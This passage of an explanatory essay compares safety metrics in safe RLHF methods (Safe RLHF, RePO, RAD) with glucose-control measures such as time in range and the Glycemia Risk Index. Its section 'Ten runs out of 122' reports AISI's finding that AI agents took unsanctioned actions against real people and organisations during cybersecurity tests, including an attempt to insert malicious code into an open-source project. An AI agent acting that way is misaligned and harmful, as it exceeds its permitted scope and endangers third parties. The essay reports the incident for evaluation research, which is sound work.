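### Safe answers offset harmful ones

With negative costs, safe answers add a second term to the first section's formula for expected cost:

E[C] = P(C > 0) × E[C | C > 0] + P(C ≤ 0) × E[C | C ≤ 0].

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 95 have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +10. The mean is (−95 + 50)/100 = −0.45, which satisfies a budget of zero. If the 95 safe answers become more cautious and their cost falls to −3, the mean falls to −2.35. The model then appears much safer and the multiplier falls faster, although the five harmful answers are unchanged.

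If safe answers cost −s and unsafe ones cost +u, a budget of zero allows an unsafe share of up to

s / (s + u).

This is 9% for s = 1 and u = 10, but 67% for s = 10 and u = 5. A mean of zero can therefore allow two in three answers to be unsafe, whereas it ruled out violations in the robot tasks because their costs were non-negative. Markov's inequality, which limited the share of high-cost episodes in those tasks, doesn't apply here because costs can be negative.

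Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging and requires

E[max(0, C)] = 0.

Averaging max(0, C) prevents safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. In the example, this average is 0.5 whether the safe answers have a cost of −1 or −3. During training, RePO updates the model on safe answers only to make them more helpful, and penalises cost only on unsafe answers. The penalty weight grows with the average of max(0, C), up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

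The team tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B and compared it with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO also limits expected cost, but it trains directly on preference data instead of using reinforcement learning. The first two safety columns in the table are based on the cost model's output, and the last is based on GPT-4o's.

| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness score | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
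|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | – | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 | 25.0% |
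| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

On Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's mean cost was well below the budget of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. The Alpaca-7B results show more clearly that the mean cost doesn't measure how often answers are unsafe. Safe RLHF and RePO had similar mean costs there (−12.50 and −13.85), but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's.

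Peng and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to reduce the number of unsafe answers. By the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO.

RePO scored slightly higher on helpfulness than the starting model in both cases, while Safe RLHF scored lower. SACPO gained the most helpfulness on Llama 3.2-3B, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe.

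Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the new constraint alone. But on Llama 3.2-3B, they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF, so some of the difference may come from faster learning. They also kept Safe RLHF's budget at zero, and Tetteh and Fleming's robot results suggest that a lower budget might have removed many of the remaining violations. The table doesn't give the average cost of the unsafe answers alone, so it doesn't show how harmful they were.

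### Limits on the tail and the whole distribution

Some later methods still limit the mean cost but give a stronger guarantee that the model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to keep the trained model's expected cost within the limit with high probability. This reduces the risk of misjudging the mean from too few answers, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the mean.

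*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) focuses instead on the tail, the outputs with the lowest rewards. It trains models to avoid toxic text and to write with a given sentiment, but the training marginally increased perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of each model's answers from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. If Q(q) is the cost below which a share q of answers falls, the constraint is

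∫ w(q) × max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where w(q) sets how much each part of the distribution counts and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights cover all answers, while weights on the highest costs only give a version that targets CVaR.

The constraint counts decreases in cost but ignores increases. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could satisfy it by lowering the cost of its safest half by 20 while its worst answers got worse. The mean would at least count those worse answers against the model. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no part of the distribution gets worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training. Putting the weight on the worst answers avoids the problem more directly, because improvements elsewhere then don't count.

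They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, using three seeds for each. The Safe RLHF baseline had a budget of −10. Before reinforcement learning, the model's mean cost was about zero and 55% of its answers were safe.

| Method | Safe answers | Mean cost, compared with Safe RLHF | Helpfulness, compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | no clear difference | similar |
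| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | higher | lower |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | no clear difference | similar |

The CVaR version had fewer than half as many unsafe answers as Safe RLHF and a less severe tail, but its mean cost was higher, so it would rank as less safe if only the mean were reported. Its reduction in mean cost from the starting model was about 8% smaller than Safe RLHF's, presumably because its training did not encourage making answers outside the tail even safer.

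Exponential weights emphasize higher costs but still count every answer. This version improved the tail without a clear loss of helpfulness, so a safer tail doesn't always require that loss. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but the version with equal weights didn't, and neither did one that targets a single point in the distribution (88%).

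The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. These shares varied by about 7 percentage points between seeds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The version with exponential weights did somewhat better. It was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

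### A limit on frequency that is really a mean

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit how often safety gets worse when a developer adapts a model to a new task. They use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. For each of 5,000 prompts with a known safe answer, they measure the degradation Δ, the fall in the log-probability the model assigns to that answer. They allow Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of these prompts.

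A count of violations jumps from one value to the next, so training can't follow its slope. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each count with

max(0, 1 + 10 × (Δ − 0.1)),

which is greater than 1 whenever Δ is above 0.1, and require its average to be at most 0.05. With these settings, the expression simplifies to max(0, 10Δ). The condition is then

mean of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005.

This is a limit on a mean with negative values set to zero, the same kind of quantity that RePO uses. Markov's inequality again implies that at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of the prompts exceed the threshold. But the condition is stricter than the original limit on frequency. If 1% of prompts have a degradation of 1 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.01, twice the limit, although only 1% exceed the threshold.

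The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 examples to classify sentiment, sort news stories or solve school maths problems, after replacing half of the examples with harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab report fewer safety regressions and better task performance than with the other methods they tested. But their constraint measures how likely the model is to repeat a recorded safe answer, and that likelihood could fall because the model chooses a different safe answer.

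### What a cost score measures

All the methods that rely on a learned cost model have a further difficulty, because its score isn't a direct measure of harm. In Safe RLHF's cost model, the probability that an answer is unsafe is

1 / (1 + e^(−C)).

A score of +10 means the network assigns a probability close to 1 that the answer is unsafe, not that the answer does ten times as much harm as one that scores +1. A plainly offensive joke could score higher than subtly dangerous medical advice. The average score of unsafe answers and the CVaR of the scores therefore partly measure the network's confidence.

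This also affects the example with 95 answers at −1 and five at +10. The formula gives an answer at −1 a 27% chance of being unsafe. If these probabilities match the true frequencies, about 26 of the 95 "safe" answers are actually unsafe, and the total is about 31 in 100 instead of five. If they don't, the true number could be very different.

Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, but the models for the next two rounds were right only about 85% of the time. The crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. The gap between 93% and 97% safe answers in RAD's results is small compared with such error rates. The ranking could still be right if the errors affect both methods equally, but a few errors matter most in the tail.

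Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the errors are partly systematic. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can dominate training. A harmless answer that is slightly riskier than the other harmless ones may then get a positive score. They also found that the cost model reacted to words instead of meaning. It classed a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". If many high scores are false alarms like these, many of the answers that a method targeting the tail suppresses could be harmless.

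The results for RePO show how much the judge can matter. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 91% of Safe RLHF's answers safe and 81% of SACPO's, but GPT-4o reversed the order, with 51% for Safe RLHF and 60% for SACPO. The two judges scored answers to mostly different prompts, so the reversal may not be due to the cost model. RePO ranked first with both judges, which supports its advantage, but the cost model used to train it rated 96% of its answers safe, while GPT-4o rated only 72% safe.

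Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone and give each answer a score from 0 to 1. Their penalty is

λ × max(0, E[C] − d).

Unlike RePO, they apply the maximum after averaging, so answers that score below d can still offset those above it. This offsetting is much weaker than before because no score can be below zero. With d = 0.05, for example, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, their mean is the expected share of unsafe answers, so it is a reasonable measure of frequency but not of severity.

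Pandit and colleagues defend keeping an average, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst one. Human judges preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, Dai and colleagues had also tried taking the cost from a safety classifier's raw scores instead of probabilities, and found this much less effective than their combination of labels and rankings.

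### Ten runs out of 122

An AI agent can take many actions in one run, so a single score for its final answer could miss most of what it did. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how to report those actions without relying on a mean.

In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table is based on these counts.

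| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share affected | Actions | Actions per run | Actions per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 0.16 | 1.9 |

An average of 0.16 actions per run would not show that 112 runs had none, or that Mythos 5 had seven times as many per run as GPT-5.6 Sol. The average also depends on which models AISI ran most often. It would have been 0.40 if AISI had run only Mythos 5.

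Even the average of 1.9 actions per affected run may not be typical of most of those runs. AISI found that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Each of Mythos 5's nine affected runs had at least one action, so one run could have had as many as nine.

The counts don't measure severity either. AISI assessed each action separately for its potential to cause harm. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the average known harm per run was zero. But AISI says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. An average of zero harm or of 0.16 actions would not show how close the agents came to causing harm.

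These figures aren't estimates of how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and errors in the instructions made some runs seem impossible to solve as intended. The runs also weren't independent, because agents in later runs found and used material left over from an earlier run. The usual formulas for margins of error assume independence, so they would give too narrow a margin for a rate based on 10 affected runs out of 122.

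## Blood glucose control: separate limits and one weighted index

A healthy body uses the hormone insulin to keep blood glucose within a narrow range. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin and have to take it, but the right dose is hard to find. High glucose damages blood vessels over years, while very low glucose can kill within hours. A dosing policy has to avoid both dangers, and reducing one often increases the other.

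Doctors long judged diabetes treatment mainly by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects a patient's mean glucose over the past two to three months. According to *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, trials since the 1990s have shown that keeping HbA1c below 7% reduces damage to small blood vessels. That is stronger evidence for using an average than a simulated benchmark can offer for its mean cost. But HbA1c doesn't show how much glucose varies, as *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* points out.

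Many patients now wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that records glucose every few minutes. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) gives an international panel's targets for these recordings. The table gives the targets for most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

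| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time below 54 mg/dL | under 1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | under 4% |
| Time in range, 70 to 180 mg/dL | over 70% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | under 25% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | under 5% |

### What each target measures

If every reading below 70 counts as an unsafe step, time below 70 is the share of time spent unsafe. Its 4% limit allows about 58 minutes a day. Time below 54, which is limited to about 14 minutes a day, helps show how low glucose falls.

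Neither share distinguishes many short lows from a few long ones. In a two-week recording, 53 lows of 15 minutes or a single low of 13 hours would each meet the 4% limit. Clinical studies therefore often count low events as well, usually including only lows that last at least 15 minutes. With a reading every five minutes, that is an unsafe streak of three steps. This rule filters out brief sensor errors, but a patient with many ten-minute lows would have no counted events.

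Separate limits also let doctors tighten one and relax another. *Time in range* reports that, for frail patients, the panel lowered the limit on time below 70 to 1% but asked for only 50% of time in range. Anyone can see from these two numbers that the panel accepted more highs in exchange for fewer lows.

Patients often meet one target and miss another. At the start of *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes, 25% met the target for time above 180, but only 13% met the one for time in range. A child who spends less than 25% of the time above 180 and at most 70% in range must spend more than 5% below 70. So at least 12% of the children met the target for time above 180 but exceeded the limit for time below 70.

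Mean glucose can hide both lows and highs. Suppose one patient stays at 140 mg/dL all day, while another spends 10% of the day at 50, 70% at 130 and 20% at 220. Both have a mean of 140, but the second patient spends 2.4 hours a day below 54, ten times the limit. The lows and highs offset each other in the mean, much as safe answers offset harmful ones in a language model's average cost.

In real patients, mean glucose tracks highs much more closely than lows. *Impact of glucose variability on the assessment of the glycemia risk index* found that mean glucose had a correlation of 0.95 with a weighted measure of time spent high and −0.33 with the same kind of measure for lows. Patients with a lower mean therefore tended to have slightly more lows. Time in range had almost no correlation with lows (−0.04).

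### Four methods, four winners

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested insulin-dosing policies on 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) in the UVA/Padova simulator, which models human glucose metabolism. According to *GUIDE* (2026), researchers still develop and test most reinforcement-learning methods for insulin dosing on this simulator.

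In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data instead of trying out doses on a patient. The data came from a PID controller, a standard algorithm in insulin pumps, which sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the sum of past gaps, and the latest change in the gap. The data covered about 208 days for each virtual patient.

The reward was the negative of a risk function. For a glucose reading g,

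risk(g) = 10 × (3.5506 × (ln(g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))².

The risk is close to zero at 140 mg/dL, 3.5 at 180 and 25 at 70. A reading of 50 has the same risk as one of 400, about 56. The reward is therefore already a weighted score that fixes how much low readings count relative to high ones. Emerson and colleagues also added a penalty of 100,000 if glucose left the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, which ends the simulation. Without this penalty, the agent could have avoided future penalties by killing the simulated patient.

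The offline methods in the table, TD3-BC, BCQ and CQL, use different ways to discourage doses unlike those in the recordings. SAC-RNN, a version of SAC with a memory, learns by trying doses in the simulator. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and doctors recommend keeping it below 36%. A test fails if glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000.

| Method | Total reward | Time in range | Time below 70 | CV | Failed tests |
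|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | −37,955 | 65.3% | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| BCQ | −41,034 | 65.8% | 1.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| CQL | −45,259 | 56.2% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN | −93,480 | 34.9% | 4.1% | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| PID | −49,077 | 61.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | 0% |

TD3-BC improved on the PID controller in both time in range and time below 70. BCQ increased time in range slightly more, by about an hour a day over PID, but its patients spent 14 minutes a day below 70 instead of 6. This is still well within the 58-minute limit. The increase came from the adolescents, whose time below 70 rose from 0.1% to 1.6%, while the children's fell from 1.7% to 1.2%.

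Each of the four learning methods is best on one of the first four measures: TD3-BC on reward, BCQ on time in range, CQL on time below 70, and SAC-RNN on CV. SAC-RNN's low CV does not show that it is safe, because its patients had high glucose 61% of the time. Emerson and colleagues think the patients' glucose varied less because it stayed near a high resting level. The high mean also lowers the CV directly, because the CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

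Time in range can also improve because patients take too much insulin. In another test, the virtual patients did so because they overestimated the carbohydrates in their meals. With larger errors, the extra insulin lowered the peaks after meals and so raised time in range under both PID and TD3-BC, but it also made low blood glucose more likely.

### A shield that traded lows for highs

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on virtual patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Its reward and cost both depend on the predicted risk over the next two hours, and the cost also discourages frequent interventions.

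The team trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others over seven simulated days. CPO kept glucose in range 87% of the time for the patient it had trained on and 77% for the others. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for six other algorithms, and the eighth performed badly on all patients.

The team then added two kinds of shield, or safety filter. A rule-based shield overrides the policy at fixed levels of glucose and active insulin. A predictive shield forecasts glucose for several possible actions and makes the risky ones less likely. The table shows results for type 1 diabetes.

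| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk Index | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 | 27.6% |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 | 36.4% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 | 24.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 | 31.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 | 39.8% |
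| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 | 28.7% |

The event rates aren't shares of time, because with time in range they add up to less than 100%.

For CPO, the rule-based shield cut low events by 85% and slightly improved time in range, but high events rose from 0.3% to 7.1%, and the Risk Index and CV got worse. A paper that reported only the first two results could call the shield a success. Kwon and colleagues conclude that such rules often reduce one safety risk while increasing another, and favour the predictive shield.

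That preference depends partly on how the Risk Index weighs lows against highs. It uses the same kind of formula as Emerson's reward, with different constants:

risk(g) = 10 × (1.509 × (ln(g)^1.084 − 5.381))².

| Glucose | Emerson's risk function | Kwon's Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| 54 mg/dL | 48.0 | 18.5 |
| 70 mg/dL | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| 180 mg/dL | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 250 mg/dL | 17.6 | 22.4 |

Emerson's function assigns a reading of 70 seven times the risk of a reading of 180, while the Risk Index assigns them equal risk. The Risk Index also assigns a higher risk to 250 than to 54. With Emerson's weights, the rule-based shield would score better, and might even score better than no shield. The event rates alone are not enough to tell, because both scores also depend on how severe the lows and highs were and how long they lasted.

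The team also writes that the predictive shield consistently reduced both low and high events for every algorithm. In type 1 diabetes, however, high events rose slightly for four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. The increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they don't show that the shield caused more high events, but the results don't support the claim of a consistent reduction.

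### A score fitted to clinicians' rankings

A doctor who changes a treatment usually improves some measurements and worsens others, and has to decide whether the change was worth it. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned such judgments into a formula in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*.

They collected two-week recordings from 225 adults who took insulin, and asked 330 experienced clinicians to rank them in sets of five, from best to worst. Each recording appeared in 22 sets. The team converted the average ranks into percentiles, with 0 as the best and 100 as the worst, and looked for the formula that best predicted them:

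GRI = 3.0 × (time below 54) + 2.4 × (time from 54 to 70) + 1.6 × (time above 250) + 0.8 × (time from 180 to 250).

The times are percentages, and the team caps the result at 100. One percentage point of time below 54 counts as much as 3.75 percentage points of time between 180 and 250.

The GRI had a correlation of 0.95 with the clinicians' rankings and explained 90% of their variance, compared with 82% for time in range alone and 89% for time in range combined with time below 70. The index is clearly better than time in range alone, but only slightly better than a formula combining two standard measures.

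Klonoff and colleagues use a hypothetical patient to show what the weights add. After a change in treatment, time below 54 falls from 8% to 3%, and time from 54 to 70 falls from 10% to 4%. Time above range increases, so time in range falls from 46% to 40%. The patient is worse off judged by time in range, but the GRI improves from 90 to 75 because the dangerous lows are less common.

But very different patients can have the same score. The team highlights two people with type 1 diabetes in its data. The table includes their time with high blood glucose, calculated from the published scores and shares.

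| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 54 | 0% | 8% |
| Time from 54 to 70 | 0% | 7% |
| Time in range | 31% | 55% |
| Time from 180 to 250 | about 43% | about 17% |
| Time above 250 | about 26% | about 13% |
| GRI | 76 | 75 |

The first patient has no lows but spends more than two-thirds of the time above 180. The second spends nearly two hours a day below 54, eight times the limit. The first probably needs more insulin, which could be dangerous for the second. The score shows that both need help but not which kind, so Klonoff and colleagues recommend calculating and showing its low and high components separately.

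Although lows have the largest weights, highs usually account for most of the score because they are much more common. For the average shares in the team's data, the GRI is about 49, and lows contribute 10 of those points. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* examined 147 children in Saudi Arabia who had few lows. The children with better scores tended to spend slightly more time below 70, so a doctor who looked only at the GRI could miss the children with the most lows.

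### When a weighted score is defensible

The main argument for a weighted score is that a doctor choosing between two treatments, or an engineer choosing between two policies, has to weigh the measures anyway, even without writing the trade-off down. A formula makes the trade-off explicit and consistent. An algorithm that optimises doses also needs a single objective, and Klonoff and colleagues note that time in range and time below 70 don't provide a well-defined one by themselves.

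The GRI's weights can also be traced to the judgments of hundreds of clinicians, so a critic can dispute those judgments or repeat the exercise with other people. Publishing the components next to the score largely answers Kaplan and Garrick's objection to treating one value as the whole of the risk. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, an analysis of a clinical trial, uses the GRI as a combined outcome and also analyses its low and high components separately.

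The clinicians' stated judgment could be wrong. They ranked recordings without knowing what later happened to the patients, which Klonoff and colleagues call the most important limitation. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* lists the score's link to long-term complications as an open question. The score also doesn't distinguish a glucose low at noon from one at night, or one long low from many short ones.

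More fundamentally, a sum lets improvement in one measure offset harm in another. Suppose a patient spends 30% of the time between 180 and 250 and the rest in range. The GRI is 0.8 × 30 = 24. A new policy removes all the highs but leaves the patient below 54 for 8% of the time. The GRI is unchanged at 3.0 × 8 = 24, and time in range has risen from 70% to 92%, but the time below 54 is eight times the most important safety limit.

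Even a GRI in the best fifth of the scale, from 0 to 20, doesn't guarantee that a patient meets the 1% limit on time below 54 mg/dL. A patient with no highs could spend 6.7% of the time below 54 and still score 20. A doctor using the score alone would have to require a GRI below 3 to guarantee the limit, which would exclude many patients who have no lows.

With a larger weight for lows, a policy would need more improvement on other measures to offset them, but it could still do so. The better solution is to apply the hard limits first and use the score only to choose among the policies that meet them. In Emerson's results, the limits on lows would exclude SAC-RNN, whatever its CV. The other methods all spent less than 4% of the time below 70, so an evaluator could reasonably use a weighted score to choose among them.

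A hard limit of 4% accepts a policy at 3.9% and rejects one at 4.1%, although the difference may be due to chance. Hard limits also don't help choose a policy if none passes. Every method in Emerson's table left glucose above 180 for at least 33% of the time, so a limit of 25% on highs would reject them all, including the PID controller. It makes sense to reserve hard limits for harms that no improvement elsewhere can make up for, such as time below 54, and use a weighted score for the rest.

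### Fixing the measures in advance

The more measures a study collects, the easier it is for authors to pick a flattering one. Emerson's results would have allowed a favourable headline for any of the four learning methods. Extra measures also make a false positive more likely. If a new method is no better than the old one, and a team compares them on five independent measures at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The probability is lower for glucose measures because they are correlated, but it is still above 5%.

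Composite scores don't remove the problem, because there are several to choose from. *From data to insights*, which describes a tool for analysing glucose recordings, includes the GRI, a separate pair of indices for low and high glucose, and another score called GRADE. Such scores can differ in whether they rate a low or a high as worse, as the two risk functions above show.

Authors can also report all their figures but interpret them selectively. Kwon and colleagues write that variation in glucose contributes to complications independently of time in range, and they count a lower CV as an advantage of their predictive shield. But the CV rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points for some policies in type 2 diabetes without a pump. They attribute this to meals that the shield recommends to prevent dangerous lows, and treat the rise as a sign of effective protection. That may be correct, but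 they don't test it, which they could do by comparing the CV with and without the meals.

Their test of patients who don't always follow the advice has a related problem. For each algorithm, they tried four strengths of the shield and reported the one with the highest time in range. If the four were equally good and their results varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest result would overstate the true time in range by about 2 points on average.

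Results also depend on which version of a policy is tested. Emerson and colleagues tested SAC-RNN as it was at the end of training, while earlier studies had selected the version that performed best on a validation test. One of those studies reported that almost half of the test runs with the final version ended in failure, which the best version's results alone would not show.

The remedy is to set the measures, limits and weights before the experiment, along with the rule for choosing which version of a policy to test. Researchers can still add other measures later if they label them as exploratory. In diabetes, the international targets already settle most of these choices. According to *Time in range*, before clinicians agreed on a common definition in 2017, studies reported time in target ranges in so many ways that readers couldn't compare them. Safe reinforcement learning has no comparable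 agreement on how to report the frequency, severity and persistence of violations.
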